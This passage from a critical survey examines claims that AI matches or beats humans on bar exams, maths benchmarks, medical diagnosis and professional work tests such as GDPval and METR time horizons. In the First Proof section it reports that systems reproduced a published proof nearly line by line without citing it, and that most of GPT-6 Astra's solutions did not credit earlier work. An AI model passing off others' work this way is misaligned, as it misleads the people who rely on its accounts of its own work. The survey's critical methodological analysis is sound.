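Here z is the number of spreads between the average and the pass mark, which the failure rate determines. The resulting percentiles imply a spread of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.3 spreads above the average, a score that beats about 62% of first-time takers. About 31% of them fail. Among the 69% who pass, GPT-4 therefore beats 62 − 31 = 31, and 31/69 is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is the figure in its own table for a score of 300.)

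The figure for essays among people who passed is the least reliable in the table. To calculate it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, half the pass mark, although some of those people pass because they do well on the multiple-choice half. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic and expects the errors to balance out. If scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.7, the essay figure is nearer the 20th percentile than the 15th, which is still poor. But he also used the score of 140 that the researchers awarded. If proper examiners had given nine points less, GPT-4's essays would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time takers.

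GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, close to the original researchers' 75.7%. It got 70.9% with only an instruction to answer the question, and 79.5% with worked examples and a carefully formatted prompt. Among first-time takers, that difference moves the model from the 64th percentile to the 87th, about as far as any change of comparison group does.

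VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. They had argued in their paper that any mistakes in grading the essays were unlikely to be big enough to change the finding that GPT-4 passed. Martínez agrees that it passed, since its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark and also above the 273 that Arizona requires. So the dispute is only about the ranking, and there Martínez has the better case. "Test takers" ordinarily means everyone who takes the exam, and the July figure, the 68th percentile, is a fair estimate for that group. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, he says that people who passed are the right group if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. But those people are new lawyers who had no professional reason to score far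 above the pass mark.

### Why a pass certifies a person

No exam can test everything a lawyer does, so examiners test a sample and infer the rest. This works because people who have the tested abilities usually have the others too. Somebody who can explain when a contract is void has probably spent three years at law school, and will also know how to look up a case and notice when a client has left something out. The inference is imperfect even for people. Martínez notes that the bar exam tests general legal principles that are not the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions.

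Inferring ability from an exam score requires separate evidence for a machine, because a machine acquires its abilities differently from a person. GPT-4's results suggest that it had some abilities without others that usually accompany them in people. Compared with first-time takers of the bar exam, it scored at the 79th percentile on the multiple-choice half and the 42nd on the written half. On the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, it scored at the 99th percentile for verbal reasoning and the 54th for writing. People's abilities are uneven too, and a good biologist may be unable to program, but GPT-4's gaps were within a single field. GPT-4 also took a closed-book exam with much of the relevant text effectively in its memory, whereas a person who can recall that much law has usually had to understand it.

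*Caveat Lector* (2024), a critical study of language models in legal practice, concludes that passing the exam once gives limited insight into how GPT-4 would handle real legal problems. It still calls the performance unquestionably impressive, because some of the tasks required drafting memos in complex cases. The written half does resemble a lawyer's work more closely than the rest of the exam, but it is also the half on which GPT-4 did worst and whose grading is most open to doubt.

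### Contamination

An exam also loses its value if the candidate has seen the questions. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a system's training data, is a serious possibility for any exam whose past papers are online. OpenAI took GPT-4's exams from public materials and found that the model had seen a minority of the questions during training. It rescored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two results. This is a sensible check, but a search for copies can miss a question that somebody has reworded or discussed on a forum.

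Outsiders could not repeat the check because OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its training data, so they have to rely on indirect methods. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) tested open models on bar questions before training them on any, to see whether they already knew the test. It could not guarantee that the models had never seen the questions, and a good score could come from either ability or memory. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) offers some evidence against pure memorisation. GPT-3.5 had also trained on large amounts of web text but failed the multiple-choice half, so having old questions online was not enough to produce a pass. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that contamination raised GPT-4's bar score, but it has not been ruled out.

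The surest remedy is to use questions written after the model was trained, or questions whose answers nobody had published. This approach is most developed in mathematics.

### The olympiad and First Proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every summer for teams of school students. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six within the contestants' time limit, writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal, which about one contestant in ten reached. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs. OpenAI recruited three former medallists, who graded its proofs independently and agreed on the scores. OpenAI's choice of its own graders is a weakness, as it was with the bar essays, but experts disagree much less about whether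 a proof is correct than about how good a memo is. The comparison group was the world's strongest school students, few of whom had done research.

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems. In its informal first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems online for a week. Some of the answers were nearly impossible to check, and according to Harvard the organisers could not always tell how much a human had helped. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure for the second round in June. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, for up to 24 hours and with no human help. Thirty specialists then refereed the anonymous solutions as they would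 for a journal. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. On one of the others, about maps between four-dimensional rectangles, no system made substantial progress. Nature reported that the models had fallen short of top mathematicians, and Husain (2026) wrote in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that "the humans are still winning."

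But no human took the test. People scored ten out of ten only because the organisers had chosen problems that their contributors had already solved. Each contributor worked on one problem in their own speciality, and some had needed months. The ten problems ranged from computability theory to von Neumann algebras, so hardly any mathematician could have solved most of them in a day. The organisers had also tried the problems on several leading models beforehand, and none of the models solved any. Choosing problems that these models failed made the test harder for machines, as it had for the reading tasks in SuperGLUE. The seven out of ten is good evidence of what the systems could do, but weak evidence of how they compared with mathematicians.

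The June test does bear on memorisation, and one problem shows how hard it is to separate memorised work from original work. The geometer Richard Schwartz set a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had recently proved after about four years of intermittent work. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve the new problem fairly quickly, and said that without it one might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published argument. One followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same letters as labels, without citing it. The solution was new in the sense that nobody had published it, but most of the ideas were Schwartz's. On a problem about random fluctuations in a heat equation, by contrast, one system found a correct proof that took a different approach from the human one and impressed the referees.

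Four months later the June scores were out of date. First Proof (2026) reports that in the October round ProofCouncil, a university team's system, solved nine problems, two more than in June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without any such system around it, solved seven. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. Only four of Astra's ten solutions adequately credited earlier work.

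### The saturation of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. Its fourth and hardest tier, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has problems that can take a specialist weeks. The system submits a final answer, often a number, and a program checks it, so a correct answer earns the point even if the reasoning behind it was unsound. GPT-5 Pro once held the record with 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

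OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to some of its problems, which raises the suspicion that its models were trained on them. Epoch therefore holds back other problems that OpenAI has not seen. An earlier OpenAI model solved 55% of the held-back problems in the fourth tier and 25% of the others in that tier. Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems, so it missed at most one that was held back. Nobody measured a human score on these problems, so the result does not show that Astra has overtaken any particular mathematicians. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so earlier scores are less reliable.

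### Problems that nobody had solved

A system cannot have memorised an answer that no one has found. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 important unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of more than $220,000, Astra's count rose to five. Writing in Lean is a heavy burden, so the same model might have solved more with ordinary proofs.

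The success rate matters because companies usually announce only their successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) summarises a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao listed what such announcements leave out: the failures, the cost, the amount of human guidance and how much of the solution was already in the literature. OpenAI's release of October 2026 did allow a rough estimate of the success rate. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), its model produced 372 results from about 4,000 open problems, and 63% of those results were full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems it tried. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

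In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They posted the proof in Lean, and checks confirmed it in under 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. Generations of mathematicians had failed to find a proof, so there was none to memorise. Memorisation therefore cannot explain what the best systems can do in mathematics. Critics can still object that the systems recombine published techniques, but mathematicians do that too.

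The proof does not show how often such an attempt succeeds. It was also not the work of a machine alone, since Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. There is no human baseline, because every person who had tried had failed. First Proof's organisers add that proving statements is only part of mathematics, and that they cannot yet measure whether a system can ask an interesting question.

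It also doesn't settle whether GPT-4's training data included the bar questions it was given in 2023. No program can check a lawyer's memo the way Lean checks a proof, so when a model writes a memo, somebody still has to judge whether the advice is right. The bar exam's essays showed how much that judgment depends on the grader.

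## Equal on cases or equal in practice: claims about doctors

Medicine looks like a promising field for comparing machines with people because some of its questions have definite answers. A biopsy can settle whether a mole was cancerous, whereas lawyers may disagree about whether a memo is good. But "better than doctors" can mean that a system gives more accurate answers about a set of images or written cases, that patients do better when they or their doctors use it, or that it can do a doctor's job. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

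In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told an audience in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton said it would take ten years at most, and that he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but "hasn't yet looked down".

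Gans, an economist who was in the audience, found the argument compelling at the time. But *Prediction Machines*, a book Gans later co-wrote, listed five jobs that people would keep in medical imaging, at least for a while. They would choose which image to take, use images during procedures, interpret the machine's output, train it on new equipment and overrule it when they had information it lacked.

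### Skin cancer and pneumonia in 2017

The forecast about reading images soon seemed to be coming true early. In January 2017, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, described a network that had first learned to recognise everyday objects from ImageNet and then trained on about 129,000 pictures of skin conditions. They compared it with 21 to 25 board-certified dermatologists on each of three tasks. The dermatologists looked at pictures of growths that a biopsy had already identified, and said whether they would treat or biopsy each one or reassure the patient. The researchers used two measures:

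sensitivity = cancers flagged / all cancers

specificity = harmless growths cleared / all harmless growths

The network gives each picture a probability of cancer and raises an alarm above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Esteva and colleagues plotted the results for every threshold as a curve. Most of the dermatologists fell below it, so the network would have beaten each of them at some threshold. A clinic would have to pick one threshold in advance, so the comparison somewhat favors the network.

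The dermatologists saw only the picture. Esteva and colleagues acknowledge that a dermatologist normally relies on more than the appearance of a single growth. *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer* describes an experiment by Haenssle and colleagues that roughly measures the effect of this restriction. When 58 dermatologists also received clinical information and photographs of the patient, their specificity rose from 71.3% to 75.7%, a significant gain, and their sensitivity rose from 86.6% to 88.9%, which could be chance. The network still had significantly higher specificity, so the missing information explains only some of its lead.

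The mix of cases was also unlike a clinic's. In one of the three tasks, 71 of the 111 pictures showed melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer. A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 64 of those melanomas and 4 harmless moles, so 94% of its alarms would be right. Among 10,000 moles that include 100 melanomas, the same system would flag 90 melanomas and 990 harmless moles, and only 8% of its alarms would be right. The same arithmetic applies to a dermatologist with those scores. A clinic can therefore learn little from good results on selected pictures about how many needless biopsies to expect.

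The pneumonia claim had a weaker basis. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The paper compared it with four Stanford radiologists, with 4 to 28 years of experience, who read 420 X-rays. They had no information about the patients and saw only the front view, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a view from the side.

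The researchers scored each radiologist and the program by how well their answers matched the other four sets of answers, not a biopsy or later diagnosis. The measure was F1, the same combination of precision and recall used in the reading tests. The program scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. One radiologist scored 0.442, higher than the program. The low scores show that the radiologists often disagreed about which X-rays showed pneumonia. A program can do well on this measure by giving the answer a typical radiologist would give, whether or not the patient was ill.

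### The reviews of 2019 and 2020

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019), a review in The Lancet Digital Health, found 82 studies that compared AI with health professionals on medical images. Only 25 tested their system on data from outside the set used to develop it, and only 14 of those tested the professionals on the same images. In these 14 studies, the systems had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the professionals.

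The review called the two equivalent, but its evidence doesn't meet the stricter standard of an equivalence test, because the margins of error were several points wide and the reviewers took the most accurate result from each study. The better-designed studies found no large gap in either direction.

In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) reviewed the design of studies that compared AI with clinicians. Of 81 studies without random assignment, 61 had abstracts describing AI as at least comparable to clinicians. Only nine collected data as patients arrived instead of using archived images, and only six of those nine took place in a working clinic. Half the studies had four or fewer human experts. Nagendran and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in 58 of the 81 studies.

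They found only two published randomised trials. One assigned 350 children at eye clinics in China to assessment by an AI system or by senior consultants. The system diagnosed cataracts with 87% accuracy, against 99% for the consultants, and recommended the right treatment 71% of the time, against 97%. In an earlier test without random assignment, the same system had scored 98% on diagnosis and 93% on treatment, which alone would have looked like another case of near-parity. The other trial, with 1,058 patients, tested a system that could help doctors without equalling them, by alerting them to possible growths during a colonoscopy. Doctors found precancerous growths in 29% of patients with the alerts and 20% without them.

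### Radiologists after ten years

The number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since Hinton's remark, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 open posts, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

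Radiologists have kept their jobs while using AI. One at the Mayo Clinic uses a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. But radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools have made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, and can spend the time they save on that work.

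Payment rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. This rule would apply even if software read every scan better, so employment figures cannot show whether radiologists or software read scans more accurately. The figures do show that a forecast about one task was a poor guide to the future of the occupation. Radiology training often takes five or six years, so the shortage would now be worse if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016.

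In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. This makes much of his forecast defensible but not his advice, which made sense only if reading images was most of a radiologist's work.

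### Microsoft's difficult cases

With language models, the comparison moved from images to diagnosis. The models had already done well on medical licensing exams, where candidates receive all the relevant facts at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which the doctor or machine has to decide what to find out. It used 304 cases that The New England Journal of Medicine had published as teaching material. Each began with a few sentences, such as a description of a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and breathing failure. The doctor or machine could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

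A language model with the full case file answered the questions. It revealed only what the player asked for, and it made up plausible results for tests the published case did not mention. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one and graded it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as correct, because treatment would be largely the same for both diagnoses.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, instructs one language model to play five doctors. They keep a ranked list of possible diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check the others' work. Microsoft compared it with 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, who had a median of 12 years' experience.

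| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent of the 304 cases. The machines' scores cover all 304, but the machines did at least as well on the recent ones. The best doctor got 41% right. Most of the accuracy came from o3, and the five simulated doctors mainly lowered the cost.

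All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and generalists would normally send many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, medical websites or language models because the published cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. The doctors therefore worked from memory on cases that the journal had picked partly for their difficulty. Nori and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of cases, and ask whether the right comparison is with a whole hospital team.

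In Microsoft's 2026 test, the doctors had reference works and still got only 36% right, which partly answers the complaint about memory. The reference works can't be credited with the whole increase in doctors' scores since 2025, because the tests and the doctors were also different.

The 2025 test included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in somebody who had none. The melanoma problem recurs here, since most people who visit a primary-care doctor do not have the kind of disease that journals publish.

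### When a person uses the system

A diagnosis on a written case helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. *Study suggests physician’s medical decisions benefit from chatbot* (Armitage, 2025) describes a Stanford study of decisions about treatment and care. A chatbot working alone outperformed doctors who had only the internet and medical references, while doctors who used a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a similar trial in which doctors with conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The AI's score did not differ significantly from that of either group that used it.

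These results suggest that doctors make better decisions on test cases when they have a chatbot, but they don't show that the doctors added anything to its answers, or what happens to patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where a language model advised the clinicians. The clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but treatment failed about as often as before.

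*American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026) reports that most patients in a February 2026 study struggled to get the expertise they needed from chatbots. In Microsoft's test, the model that stood in for the patient answered every question in clinical language. A real patient may leave out an important symptom or not recognize it as a symptom.

Some evidence from real patients is also favourable. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice assistant to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it in the usual way.

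### The dispute of 2026

In August 2026 JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, published an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the researcher Abe Baker-Butler, and Vinod and Neal Khosla. They argued that language models already rival or outperform doctors at gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic diseases. They expected AI to be ready to do "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work without supervision by 2030.

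Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists their evidence, which includes Microsoft's 2025 result and the insulin trial. In another study, physicians who judged 159 simulated consultations rated Google's system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, and human doctors 50% of the time. Two of the argument's four co-authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

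The essay argues that a supervising doctor could make care worse. Emanuel and his co-authors cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Combining the two improved results where people alone did better than AI alone, but worsened them where AI alone did better. The essay also cites a review of 52 clinical studies, but this gives weaker support because it found only that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone.

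An invented example shows how supervision can backfire. A doctor checks 10,000 AI decisions, corrects 80% of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 0.5% of its correct decisions.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the AI alone | 1,000 | 10 |
| AI mistakes the doctor misses | 200 | 2 |
| Correct decisions the doctor overrules | 45 | 50 |
| Mistakes after supervision | 245 | 52 |

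The same doctor prevents 755 mistakes in one column and adds 42 in the other. With these rates, supervision does harm only if the AI is wrong in fewer than about 0.6% of cases. Supervision can therefore help even when the AI is better than the doctor, depending on how well the doctor can tell when the AI is wrong. A doctor who catches few of the AI's mistakes and often overrules it when it is right would do harm even at much higher AI error rates.

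John Whyte, the association's chief executive, replied that he does not think merely carrying out a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, according to Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. The association's new framework for doctors includes human connection and clinical judgment among their lasting responsibilities. Whyte's reply largely fails to address the essay's claim, which is about thinking tasks. The essay grants that robots cannot yet perform surgery or deliver a baby on their own. Whyte also objected that some of the studies were simulations and that some contradicted the essay's conclusion. The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly wrote that the claim "remains unproven", according to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*.

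At the end of September, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). The association and five specialist societies replied that presenting AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise (Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). The same week, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care in the United States.

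Emanuel and his better-informed critics disagree about whether doing better on simulated tasks leads to better results for patients. Ranji doubts that it does, because hospitals have often improved the things they measure without making patients healthier, and the Kenyan trial fits that pattern. But clinicians made the decisions in that trial, so Emanuel's side can reply that it tested a combination of person and AI, which they expect to do worse than AI alone. The evidence that patients struggled with chatbots is harder for them to answer, because an AI working alone also has to get the facts from the patient.

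On written cases, the evidence now clearly favours AI over doctors. Researchers would have to randomly assign real patients to AI alone or to a doctor who uses it to find out whether patients would do better without a doctor checking the AI. Emanuel blames the shortage of real-world studies partly on unsettled rules about regulation, liability and payment, which is a fair explanation but not evidence that AI alone would do better. Researchers also lack a good measure of how doctors perform in everyday care. Emanuel says doctors' rate of missed diagnoses is high, "but we don't know exactly how high".

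## Equal on work products: claims about professional occupations

Reports, spreadsheets, slides and most other products of office work are harder to score than a diagnosis, which an examiner can mark right or wrong. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of such work named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) said that the best models were "already approaching the quality of work produced by industry experts".

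### How GDPval works

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they took the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, usually five. GPT-4o classified every task that a US government database lists for each occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency, were digital. This produced 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year, including lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also registered nurses, concierges and supervisors of police officers.

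Professionals from each occupation wrote the tasks. They had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work the professional produced in response, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals reviewed each task about five times. The researchers published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, and used those for the human judging. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

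Other members of the same occupation then received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour. For the main results, each model attempted each task three times and three people judged each attempt. The judging was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

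The human baseline was demanding because the professionals had strong records and each was answering a request of their own. But it included only one person's work per task, so the results don't show how often a second professional with the same experience would have matched the first, which would be the natural standard for a claim of parity. The judges agreed with one another 71% of the time.

### Counting ties

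The main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which judges rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 47.6%. OpenAI's announcement described this as "just under half the tasks". The paper gives the same figure but says that models matched or outperformed the experts in "just over half".

Invented results for three models, each with 100 comparisons, show how much the treatment of ties matters.

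| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Wins alone | Ties count half | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 18 | 52 | 48% | 30% | 39% | 37% |
| Model B | 45 | 3 | 52 | 48% | 45% | 47% | 46% |
| Model C | 41 | 18 | 41 | 59% | 41% | 50% | 50% |

Models A and B have the same win-or-tie rate, and both lose most of their comparisons with professionals. Model B is nearly as good as the professionals, but judges who see a difference between model A's work and a professional's choose the professional's almost two times out of three. The professionals' win-or-tie rate against model A is 70%. That rate and model A's add up to more than 100% because every tie counts for both sides.

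Model C is exactly as good as the professionals, and its win-or-tie rate is 59%. So a rate of 50% does not mean parity, although people often read it that way. A model at 50% with 18 ties in 100 comparisons would win 32 and lose 50. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard reports wins alone as well as wins plus ties, so readers can use it to tell a model like A from one like B.

The number of tasks also limits the precision. Each of the 220 tasks was compared nine times, for a total of 1,980 comparisons, but repeated ratings of the same task add less information than new tasks would, as with Microsoft's 181 sentences. The margin of error on 47.6% is therefore between two and seven points either way. Figures for a single occupation are based on five tasks, which is too few to say that AI has matched pharmacists, for example.

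### From "approaching" to "the AGI era"

In GDPval's cost analysis, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in spring 2024, succeeded on 12.5% of the comparisons, and GPT-5, released in summer 2025, succeeded on 39.0%. When the researchers later updated their results, several models were above 50%, and the best won or tied roughly 74% of its comparisons. That model lost about 26%, so unless nearly half of its comparisons were ties, it won more often than it lost and was, by that version of the test, better than the professionals at producing the deliverables.

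These are human judgments. OpenAI also trained an automated grader to predict which deliverable the judges would prefer, and it agreed with them 66% of the time. OpenAI called it less reliable than the professionals and did not use it to replace them. Other GDPval figures are not comparable with either the human or the automated results. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the top score, 1890, on its own version of the test. The firm's scale ranks models against each other but does not show how often a model's work equals a professional's.

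The wording of the claims grew stronger faster than the evidence did. In its first announcement, OpenAI wrote "approaching" and listed the test's limitations, but Axios used a bolder headline, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Tejal Patwardhan told Axios that the test was "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI". OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and in September 2026 it said that GPT-6 Astra probably marked the arrival of AGI. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

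OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted, though it had built the test to measure economically valuable work. It made its boldest claim about such work in Astra's launch text, which said that the model handled "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". It supported this mainly with tests of computer use, software, mathematics and science. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. None of this shows that Astra would do badly on GDPval.

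### What a hundred times cheaper means

In 2025 OpenAI also said that models did the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. Those figures leave out the time a person needs to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate a fairer figure. A professional asks the model, reviews the result, and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

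A professional needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a deliverable. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and succeeds 39% of the time, and the professional has to do the task in the other 61% of cases. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as before, compared with 90 times if review and redone work are left out. GPT-4o failed so often that using it made professionals slower. With these review times, a model has to succeed on more than about 28% of tasks to save any time. At 74%, a professional would finish in a little over half the usual time.

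The calculation assumes that a person always checks the model's work but not a colleague's, which somewhat biases the result against the model. It also leaves out the cost of mistakes that the reviewer misses.

### Whole freelance projects

A month after GDPval, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, reported a very different result. It tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. The agents received the client's brief and files and had to produce everything the client had ordered. Evaluators compared the result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would have accepted it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

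The results from the two tests are compatible. The freelance projects were longer, with a median of about 11 hours of human work compared with five for GDPval's published tasks, and GDPval's results show that win-or-tie rates fall as tasks get longer. The projects also relied heavily on visual and three-dimensional work, which models then did poorly. In addition, one bad part can spoil a whole project. If a project has five parts and a model does each acceptably 80% of the time, independently, all five will be acceptable only 33% of the time.

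The choice of work affects both numbers. GDPval chose occupations by total wages and kept only tasks that fit in a prompt, while the freelance projects came from the kinds of work clients send to strangers online. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject choosing tasks by their share of the economy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and tested only those. The best model scored 12%. Their test deliberately leaves out government work, one of the sectors where the best models of 2025 came closest to GDPval's professionals.

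### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs, since a model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

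METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes an average of their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a k of 1. It succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. If its users need it to succeed four times out of five, its horizon is half an hour, not two hours.

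A model's 50% success rate at its time horizon is an average across tasks, not its chance of succeeding on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

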